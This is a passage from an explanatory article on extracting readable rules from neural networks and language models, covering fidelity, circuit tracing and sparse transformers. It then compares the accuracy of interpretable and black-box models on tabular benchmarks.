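
- If A and B are on, the unit is on.
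- If A and C are on, the unit is on.
- If B and C are on, the unit is on.

The rules make it obvious that D never affects the output, although its weight is not zero. If the threshold falls from 5 to 4, D does matter, because D plus any one of the other inputs is enough to reach it. The number of rules then doubles to six.

Suppose a unit has ten inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 5, so it switches on if at least five inputs are on. An ordinary rule has to list five particular inputs, and there are 252 ways to choose five from ten. All 252 rules are needed, because when exactly five inputs are on, only the rule that lists those five applies. A unit that switches on when at least 10 of 20 inputs are on needs 184,756 rules.

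A unit that switches on when at least 5 of its 10 inputs are on can be described in one line, but restating it as rules that join their tests with "and" takes 252 rules, one for each combination of five inputs. Each combination needs its own rule because any input can make up for another that is missing. If a unit in the next layer requires at least five of ten such units, rewriting it in terms of the original inputs could take 252⁶ rules, or about 256 trillion, before any simplification. Most units in modern networks give a graded output instead of switching on or off, so rules can only approximate them by dividing the output into ranges.

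### Concepts spread over many units

Even a short list of rules is useful only if a reader can tell what each rule tests. An input to the first layer might be "fever", but the inputs to a deeper layer are the outputs of other units, which usually have no name. Networks tend to use distributed representations, in which each concept corresponds to a pattern across many units and each unit is part of many such patterns.

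In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give this as one likely reason why single units in language models respond to unrelated things. Two units are enough to show how it works. Suppose they represent three concepts with these patterns:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | −0.5 | 0.87 |
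| Z | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, a later unit multiplies the two values by the concept's pattern and adds the results. If only X is present, the test for X gives 1 and the tests for Y and Z give −0.5, so a threshold of 0 identifies X correctly. If X and Y are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87). The tests for X and Y give 0.5 each, and the test for Z gives −1, so the answers are still right. If all three are present, the patterns cancel and every test gives 0. The arrangement works as long as the three concepts rarely occur together.

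A rule about unit 1 alone would be of little use here, because a value of 0.5 could mean "X and Y" or "X and Z", and only unit 2's value shows which.

### Reading the weights

Researchers have tried to extract rules from neural networks since at least the late 1980s, in some cases by examining the weights. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin developed KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network). KBANN takes a rough set of rules from an expert, converts it into a network with a unit for each conclusion, and trains the network on examples. Another program then turns the trained network back into rules of the form "if at least M of these N tests hold".

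For each unit, the program sorts the weights into groups of similar size and replaces each weight with its group's average. It removes groups that cannot affect whether the unit switches on, then adjusts the thresholds and writes out the rules. For example, a trained unit might have weights of 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 1.1 for inputs A, B, C and D, and a threshold of 5. The program would average the first three weights to 3, drop the fourth and print "if at least 2 of A, B and C". This rule gives the same answer as the original unit for all 16 combinations of inputs.

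Towell and Shavlik tested the method on problems such as recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene. They reported that the extracted rules came close to the network's accuracy. But KBANN's networks were unusually well suited to rule extraction. Their units had names because they came from an expert's rules, and the units behaved almost like switches. A network that starts from random weights normally has neither property, and its weights may not fall into neat groups.

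### Querying the network as a teacher

The other approach ignores the weights and uses only the network's outputs. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, grows a decision tree that imitates a network. An ordinary tree learner soon runs short of data because each split divides the examples. After eight successive even splits, 1,000 examples leave about four per branch. TREPAN can generate more examples that belong in a branch and use the network to label them. It extends the branch that is expected to most improve the tree's agreement with the network, and its tests can take the "M of N" form.

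This works for any model that produces outputs, even if its weights are secret. But the invented cases may be unrealistic, such as a pregnant man, and the network's outputs for them may be erratic. TREPAN reduces this risk by drawing each feature's values from their distribution in the training data, but impossible combinations can still occur.

Researchers still extract rules from small networks. Re-RX with J48graft trains a network, uses its weights to discard irrelevant attributes, and grows rules from what remains. The rules use categories first, such as the status of a bank account, and add measured quantities only where the categories are not accurate enough. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) compares Re-RX with J48graft to several other methods on ten datasets, including RuleCOSI+, which condenses a large collection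 of decision trees into a rule list. RuleCOSI+ was more accurate on average and produced fewer rules.

The paper argues that its lists are nevertheless harder to read, because each rule depends on the ones before it. To measure this, it proposes the average number of conditions behind a decision. Suppose three rules have two conditions each and decide 50%, 30% and 20% of cases. If their order does not matter, the average is 2. In a rule list, the second rule involves four conditions and the third six, so the average is 3.4. Re-RX did much better than RuleCOSI+ on this measure. But the measure does not cover everything that makes a rule obscure. In a set of rules about loans, RuleCOSI+ compared the credit amount with 10,841.5, and the paper points out that readers cannot easily see the reason for that number.

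### What a fidelity score leaves out

If f(x) is the network's answer for case x and R(x) is the answer the extracted rules give, their fidelity on N cases is

fidelity = (number of cases with R(x) = f(x)) / N.

A rule set with 95% fidelity on 10,000 cases agrees with the network on 9,500 of them and gives a different output on the other 500. The score does not show which 500. If 600 of the cases are patients with asthma and all 500 disagreements are among them, the rules match the network for only 17% of asthmatic patients, even though overall fidelity is still 95%.

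A high fidelity score can also be trivial. If a network classifies 95% of patients as low-risk, the single rule "everyone is low-risk" has a fidelity of 95% but doesn't show how the network identifies the other 5%.

Fidelity is also different from accuracy. If a network chooses between two answers and is right in 90% of cases, rules with 95% fidelity may be right in between 85% and 95% of them. They reach 95% if every disagreement corrects one of the network's mistakes. Such rules might be the better model, but they would be a misleading description of the network because they would leave out half of its mistakes.

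### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not rely on explanations of this kind for high-stakes decisions. She reasoned that an explanation could replace the original model if the two agreed perfectly, and that otherwise it would be wrong about some cases. A person affected by a decision cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong about their case. An organisation that uses both also has to check both the model and the explanation.

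An explanation can also use different information than the model it explains. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, with a simpler model that depended on race, and treated this as evidence about COMPAS. Rudin replied that COMPAS seemed to depend on age in a way the simpler model could not represent, so the approximation might show an effect of race that was not in the score. She recommended using models that people can read from the start, and believes they are usually as accurate or nearly as accurate.

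Eight rules can reproduce every answer of a correct multiplexer network, so anyone who has those rules no longer needs the network. A defender of extraction can still treat the network as a tool for finding better rules. In TREPAN, for example, the network can label thousands of extra cases for building a tree, which could then be used on its own.

An imperfect explanation can also help people find faults in a network. If the rules extracted from a network treat asthma as protective, a researcher can test whether the network does too. If it doesn't, the researcher has lost only the time the test took. But rules that show no fault are weak evidence that the network has none, since the fault may lie in cases where the rules don't match the network.

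Rudin's advice is also difficult to follow when no readable model can perform the task. Nobody has written a rule set that can hold a conversation or write working software as well as a language model. Researchers can only try to understand the language model itself, and recent work has concentrated on its internal steps.

### Rules from transformer attention

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in two kinds of layers. Feed-forward layers work on each token separately, while attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. An attention layer has several heads, each of which scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and then averages the information at those tokens, weighted by these scores.

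Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They first had to deal with superposition. For this they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The entries, called features, often correspond to something a person can name. The researchers then looked for three kinds of rule that connect the features entering a head with those leaving it:

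| Kind of rule | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | A Canadian city, then later "speaks" | Makes "English" more likely |
| Absence | "Montreal", then later "speaks" | Makes "English" less likely |
| Counting | "games" several times | Strengthens a feature with each repetition |

The input dictionary has 24,576 features, which form about 600 million possible pairs. For each output feature, the program takes the 100 earlier-token features that promote it most. It combines each of these with the 100 current-token features that direct the most attention to it, and ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs. It then predicts that the output feature is active if the text contains any of the top-ranked pairs.

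One feature needed only one rule, "If" followed later by "then". About 100 skip-gram rules fitted a majority of features well, but the fit was worse in higher layers. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and Friedman and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,048 features for each. At 100 rules per feature, the attention layers alone would need about 29 million rules, in a model that is tiny by current standards. The method also does not describe in words the output features that the rules lead to.

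The test of fit was fairly easy. It compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that did not activate it at all. Random texts seldom resemble the strongest examples, so the test rarely includes a case where a rule applies but the feature stays inactive. For one feature, the extracted rule was "://" followed later by "com", which suggests that the feature detects the end of a web address. But "twitter" in the address draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Someone who looked only at examples that activate the feature would probably miss this exception.

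Such exceptions are common. The paper reports absence rules for more than a quarter of first-layer features in its abstract and more than a third in its introduction. Inserting a suppressing word into texts that matched a first-layer rule weakened the feature, and inserting more copies weakened it further.

### Circuit tracing

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, do not look for general rules. Their method, circuit tracing, describes how a model arrived at one token for one prompt:

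1. Researchers train a replacement for the feed-forward layers. It produces nearly the same outputs from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. They run it on the prompt and add error terms wherever it differs from the original model. They also copy the original's attention weights without explaining them.
3. A program calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
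4. The program removes the weaker contributions, and people label the remaining features and group similar ones.
5. The researchers suppress or add features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The replacement is far from exact. For an 18-layer test model, a replacement with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts the original got wrong and the easiest ones, on which it was at least 80% confident. The replacement's reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

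Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This part of the computation works much like two chained rules, one that finds the state and another that finds its capital. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well.

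The model adds numbers differently from the way people learn at school. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which is not how it learned to add. MYCIN's explanations were more reliable in this respect because it printed the rules it had used.

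Some of the features for addition are close to condition-action rules. One means "if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum ends in 5", and it is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. For example, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why a network needs such intermediate steps. Suppose a single unit adds a contribution from each of two numbers and switches on if the total is above a threshold. If it is on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four contributions. A single unit therefore cannot detect that the sum is 5 without also responding to a wrong sum.

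The same computation may have more than one good description. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* finds that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotation. On a clock face with ten hours, neighboring digits are 36 degrees apart. Adding 6 and 9 gives 216 + 324 = 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. This single operation covers all 100 pairs of last digits, whereas a table of rules needs an entry for each pair. Ameisen and colleagues consider their features broadly compatible with this account.

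Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases that had worked, and believe that even in those they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The labels can also be wrong. In the addition study, the researchers first labeled the feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5". They discovered the mistake only because they could test the feature on every two-digit sum, and most features have no such complete list of cases to test.

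Another large gap is that the method does not explain attention weights. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model had copied the "B" from the right option, but not how it had identified that option, which depended on those weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to show which pairs of features direct attention.

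### Transformers with few connections

Circuit tracing tries to untangle a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks to be less tangled. After each training step, their program kept the largest weights in each table and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

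The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each one, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task while every other unit stayed fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from the full network also made the network much worse at that task.

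One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark. The rule "if a double mark opened the string, close it with a double mark, otherwise with a single one" describes both the circuit's answers and the steps that lead to them.

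Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the average is high enough, it closes both lists. The rule "if the list is inside another list, close both" only approximates this, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers could also make the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting extra open brackets in a comment before it.

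The simple rule would have had high fidelity on short lists, but no score on those lists could have shown where it would stop working.

The explanations cover very little so far. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day of work for each. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, so the researchers do not expect to build a leading model this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their internal values. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker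 effect.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights rather than whole circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of ordinary models. An explained weight is still one connection, and it can play different roles in different circuits.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

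Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for internal patterns that a model can readily express in words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens averages an internal pattern's effect on the model's later output over many contexts. This links the pattern to words it tends to make the model produce, even if the model does not produce them in a given case.

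The researchers call the set of these patterns the J-space. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that it lies in a band of intermediate layers. In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

The J-space resembles the store of facts that the rules share in a rule-based system. The lens shows which concepts are in the store, but not the rules that use them. It also covers only part of what the model does. Anthropic reports that the J-space is not involved in most of Claude's behaviour, including correct grammar, fluent phrasing and the recall of simple facts. When researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but could no longer do more complex reasoning.

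### Telling a close match from an average one

A computer can confirm that rules match a network exactly if it can test every possible input, as with the small multiplexer network. Thirty yes-or-no inputs give only about a billion combinations, which is manageable for a small network. A close match is also likely if a network performs one narrow task for which people already know a procedure. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes small transformers that do only arithmetic. They are 99.999% accurate, and their internal circuits correspond to operations such as carrying and borrowing.

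A description of a network can be right on average but fail on rare inputs. An earlier model of this kind added five-digit numbers well but made mistakes when a carry passed through four further digits, as in 77,778 + 22,222. If all digits are random, only about one sum in 22,000 has this pattern. A test on 10,000 random sums would probably contain none, so the rules of ordinary addition could appear to describe the model perfectly.

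If the rules and the network agree on all n randomly chosen test cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 10,000 cases, that is about one in 3,300. Adding more random cases lowers this limit only slowly, so it is usually better to look for disagreements deliberately, for example by testing cases close to a rule's threshold, unusually long inputs, cases where two rules conflict, and groups that are rare in the data. Testers should also report fidelity separately for each group that matters.

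These tests compare only answers. To test whether a network also follows the steps in a description, researchers have to change something inside it, as they did when they replaced Texas with California. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in a replacement model and in the original it imitated, the effects were similar one layer later but grew less alike over later layers, so each step in a chain needs its own test. TREPAN's trees cannot be tested this way, because their branches do not refer to anything inside the network.

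## How much accuracy readable rules give up

The pneumonia researchers rejected their most accurate models, the neural networks, because nobody could read them. Many people in machine learning expect to have to choose between accuracy and readability every time. Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests (models that combine the outputs of many decision trees), argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. A forest is usually more accurate than a single tree, but nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once. DARPA, the American defence research agency, later illustrated the same idea in a chart, with deep neural networks as the most accurate and least explainable models and decision trees near the other end.

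Cynthia Rudin objected that no data lay behind the chart. In her view, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on properly prepared tables with meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure. She adds that a readable model helps people notice faults in the data, and that correcting them can make the next model more accurate. For images, she recommends neural networks with built-in explanations.

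### The argument from Rashomon sets

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from an observation in the same 2001 paper by Breiman. Many quite different models can reach almost the same accuracy on one dataset. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models in a family F whose error is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best model, f\*:

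R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f\*) + ε }.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the family that belong to this set. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr argued in 2022 that a large ratio makes it likely that some simple model is also accurate. In the easiest version of the argument, the simple models are treated as a random sample of the family. If there are m of them and the ratio is r, the chance that at least one is in the Rashomon set is 1 − (1 − r)^m. With 5,000 simple models and a ratio of one in 1,000, this chance is 99.3%. With a ratio of one in a million, it is 0.5%.

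Real simple models are not a random sample, so the argument holds only if every good complex model also has a simple one close to it. This can fail, for example when the output is 1 if an odd number of six binary digits are 1. A rule that tests fewer than six digits matches as many inputs with output 0 as with output 1, so it is right only half the time. A correct unordered rule set needs 32 rules for output 1, each testing all six digits, even though a person can state the function in one sentence.

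A simple, accurate model can still exist when the ratio is small. Eight short rules give the right answer for every input to the 6-bit multiplexer, but of the 2⁶⁴ possible functions of six binary digits, only 679,121 agree with the multiplexer on at least 60 of the 64 inputs, a ratio of about four in 100 trillion.

The extension of CORELS mentioned earlier can list the whole Rashomon set for short rule lists, and TreeFARMS (2022) can do the same for small decision trees. Larger families contain too many models to list, so researchers draw models at random and estimate what share of them comes close to the best. The result depends on the family and on the tolerance, ε. If ε is one percentage point, a model in the set could make up to 10,000 more mistakes than the best one on a lender's million applications.

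Semenova, Rudin and colleagues later argued that noise tends to enlarge the ratio. If chance partly determines the outcome, a complex model has little more to learn than a simple one. Readable models should therefore give up the least accuracy on problems where no model predicts very well.

### Predicting reoffending

The COMPAS data cover about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will face a new charge within two years. Angelino and colleagues found that a CORELS rule list using only age, sex and number of prior offences was right for roughly two-thirds of the people left out of training. This was about as accurate as random forests and other complex methods, and as COMPAS itself, whose questionnaire has 137 items. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid got a similar result in 2018 using logistic regression instead of rules. Their model, based on age and number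 of previous convictions, was right for 66.8% of defendants, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS.

The extra complexity of COMPAS therefore did not make it more accurate on these data. But about 55% of the defendants had no new charge, so always predicting "no" would be right 55% of the time. All the methods improve on this by little more than ten percentage points, perhaps because the records contain little else that helps predict new charges. The result does not show how well rules would perform on outcomes that depend strongly on many inputs.

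### SupRB and EVOTER against other models

Physical measurements are a harder test, because a good model can explain nearly all of their variation. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023) compared SupRB, their system for evolving small rule sets, with XCSF, single decision trees and random forests in *SupRB in the Context of Rule-based Machine Learning Methods*. The table gives the mean squared error on test data, scaled so that always predicting the average would score about 1. Model size is in brackets, counted in rules for SupRB and XCSF, end points for the single tree, and trees for the forest.

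| Dataset | SupRB | XCSF | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.07 (3) | 0.06 (1,923) | 0.06 (556) | 0.04 (194) |
| Aerofoil noise | 0.16 (33) | 0.12 (1,618) | 0.27 (68) | 0.06 (228) |
| Concrete strength | 0.14 (28) | 0.17 (482) | 0.17 (111) | 0.09 (91) |
| Cooling load of buildings | 0.03 (12) | 0.02 (708) | 0.08 (27) | 0.04 (122) |

The accuracy lost by using readable rules varies widely between these datasets. On aerofoil noise, SupRB leaves about 16% of the variation unexplained, compared with 6% for the forest. On cooling load, SupRB is slightly more accurate than the forest. Heider and colleagues doubt that the differences on the power plant and cooling data matter in practice.

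SupRB did better than the single tree on three datasets and slightly worse on the power plant dataset, where the tree had 556 end points and SupRB had three rules. These counts exaggerate the difference in size, because an end point holds one number while a SupRB rule has two limits and a weight for every feature. With four features, the three rules still contain only 39 numbers, including the constants. SupRB's size also depends on its settings, and the earlier figures for the same four datasets were somewhat larger.

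Shahrzad and colleagues report that EVOTER loses almost no accuracy. On each of four classification tasks, it was one percentage point less accurate than a random forest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its accuracy was within one point of a single decision tree's.

The EVOTER paper also reports that its rule sets are far smaller than decision trees, but some of its counts cannot be right. On a task that involves recognising six activities, such as walking and sitting, from a phone's motion sensors, EVOTER's rules used 35 conditions and the decision tree reportedly used 262,143 tests. The training data contained only about 7,200 cases, and even a tree that separated every case would need fewer tests than that. The reported figure equals 2¹⁸ − 1, the size of a completely full tree with 18 levels of tests, so it was probably calculated from the tree's depth. EVOTER's rules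 may still be much shorter than the tree, but not thousands of times shorter.

Shahrzad and colleagues also compared EVOTER with neural networks at choosing treatments. For heart failure, the best rule sets had an average predicted death rate of 10.8% and the best networks 10.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76). These networks were small, with one middle layer of 16 units. For diabetes, the networks did better both at avoiding readmission (p = 0.0012) and at improving patients' condition on discharge (p = 0.0327). The first p-value is strong evidence of a real difference, although the researchers call the difference "barely significant". Neither p-value measures the size of the difference. Both comparisons use predicted outcomes, so better scores might not mean better results in a hospital.

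### Tabular foundation models

Larger comparisons on tabular data rarely include rule sets, but they do include other readable models. One is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which descends from the model Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, where each feature has a separate curve. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares EBMs with other readable methods on 216 datasets. On the 137 datasets where the task was predicting a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best. Decision trees with at most six levels did less well. On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, most methods performed too similarly to produce a stable ranking.

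A likely reason is that trees, like rules with constant outputs, predict numbers in steps. A tree might give the same price for every flat between 80 and 100 square metres. This matters less for a yes-or-no answer, where the model only has to place the boundary correctly. The choice among readable models can therefore affect accuracy considerably, but the study included no black-box model, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable one.

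Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, did include black boxes. The newest are tabular foundation models, neural networks that train in advance on many tables. Such a network takes a new table of labelled examples as part of its input and predicts further rows without any change to its weights. TabICLv2 was the strongest overall. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four collections of datasets:

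| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, foundation model | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost, many combined trees | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| RealMLP, ordinary neural network | 84.6 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| EBM, readable curves | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

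The EBM's results against CatBoost and RealMLP support Rudin's claim. It trails CatBoost by at most two points and does better than RealMLP on two of the four collections. But it trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, and the gap on the TALENT collection amounts to about 51 more mistakes in every 1,000 cases. Choosing a readable model now gives up more accuracy than it did in 2019, when Rudin made her argument, because the best black boxes have improved.

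The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets, and no model was trained on more than 1,600 rows, so the gaps could differ on larger tables. The comparison also contains no rule sets or single trees. *XNNTab* (2025) includes single trees, but no foundation model. It scores models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight. Across its seven datasets, a decision tree scored 0.015 to 0.19 lower than XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. A short rule list could lose more or less than this.

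### Where rule learners fall behind

The gap is wider on tasks that require a long series of actions or have very many inputs. Schönberner and colleagues describe a study by Steinberger and colleagues that ran XCS on 51 problems from five reinforcement learning benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. XCS was competitive on the simpler problems and coped well with noise, but failed completely on two of the five benchmarks.

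Some failures of this kind have causes other than readability. In a separate study of 26 mazes, a related family of rule learners could not fully distinguish places that looked the same. If two corridors look identical but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other, a rule that tests only the current view must choose the same action in both. A neural network with the same view and no memory would have the same problem. The researchers suggest adding memory, which rules could also use.

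High-dimensional data cause a different difficulty, because a rule can combine features in so many ways. With 2,048 features, there are about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion groups of three that a rule could test, even before the learner chooses any thresholds. A neural network does not search these combinations one by one, because training adjusts all its weights together. On datasets with this many features, ASCS+R, a rule learner from 2024, was more accurate than two older classifier systems and used fewer rules. It also beat other readable methods and rivalled some black boxes, but large deep networks were still more accurate.

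The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is a third case. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. Schönberner and colleagues report that XCS and a simpler classifier system solved a variety of puzzles with windows of 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 cells, but failed with larger windows. Each cell can be any of ten colours, so a 3 × 3 window has a billion possible contents and a 5 × 5 window has 10²⁵.

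Current language models do far better on these puzzles, but the results are not directly comparable. A language model's score is usually the share of puzzles it solves in a fixed test set, while the classifier systems' result is a list of window sizes they could handle. Language models also have much more training data and computing power, so their lead does not measure the effect of readability alone.

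### Inputs with and without names

Rules do well on tables partly because people have already summarised the raw data into useful columns. For example, "number of prior offences" reduces a long record to one number that is relevant to the prediction, and a rule needs only one test to use it.

A single pixel means little by itself. Suppose a program must decide whether a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels contains a vertical line of five black pixels. The line can start in six places in each of ten columns, so rules about pixels need 60 conditions, one for each position. If the image must contain two such lines in different columns, the number rises to 1,620. With an input called "number of columns that contain a line", one rule is enough for either task. Neural networks for images learn something like this input by applying the same small set of weights at every position.

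The activity data show a milder version of this effect. When Shahrzad and colleagues gave EVOTER 561 features that people had designed to summarise the phone's signals, it reached 96% accuracy. With 1,152 raw measurements of the same activities instead, its accuracy fell to 93% and its rules grew from 35 conditions to 61. The random forest also lost three points, so the poorer inputs hurt the black-box model too. The researchers recommend deep learning for large collections of text, sound and images, and consider evolved rules competitive on tables with familiar features.

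People can sometimes supply the missing features by hand. Schönberner and colleagues describe a system that detects engine faults from sound. Its developers calculated features from the recordings, such as the strength of different frequencies, and then learned rules from them. The rules were right in 98.6% of cases, well ahead of conventional machine-learning models. This works if experts know which features matter. Nobody has written down a set of measurements for photographs of animals that works as well as the features a network learns.

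### A readable layer over learned features

Some researchers combine the two approaches by having a neural network learn the features and a simple model make the final prediction from them. *XNNTab* does this for tables. It splits the internal values of an ordinary network into features that are active only in some cases, describes these features with learned rules, and predicts from a weighted sum of the features. Its scores stayed within 0.01 of the original network's on all seven datasets. On the dataset where a decision tree did worst, *XNNTab* scored 0.634, against 0.448 for the tree and 0.638 for XGBoost.

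This closes most of the gap, but the reader relies on the descriptions. If a feature is active for 100 people and the rule describing it fits only 90 of them, the predictions for the other ten depend on something the rule does not mention. Replacing the feature with the rule would remove this mismatch but could also lower accuracy.

TICL³, a system by Eisenberg and colleagues, fits one weighted sum of the original features to TabICLv2's predictions for a whole dataset. For each new case, it finds the 400 training cases that TabICLv2 represents as most similar and fits a correction to them. This gives a weighted sum for that case that a person can check by hand. TICL³ came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2 on the four collections and did better than CatBoost on all of them.

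TICL³'s advantage over an ordinary weighted sum depends on how TabICLv2 chooses similar cases, which nobody can read. On ten datasets, the shared weighted sum alone was right in 76.1% of cases, and adding the correction raised this to 89.9%. The weights do not show why TabICLv2 treated certain cases as similar. A feature with a weight of zero can still change the answer by changing which 400 cases the system selects. On artificial data where the researchers knew which features determined each answer, TICL³'s ranking of the features scored an average of only 0.54 out of 1 for identifying them.

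Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues presented in 2020, add a readable layer to image classification. They first predict concepts that people have labelled in the training images, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A second model then identifies the species from those concepts alone. The researchers found them competitive with ordinary networks at identifying birds and grading knee X-rays, but people have to choose the concepts and label thousands of images.

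Later studies showed that the concept scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. A score of 0.83 for "red wing" instead of 0.79 might help the second model tell two red-winged species apart, although a reader would read both scores the same way. Rounding every score to yes or no prevents this, but it also removes information that may have made the model accurate.
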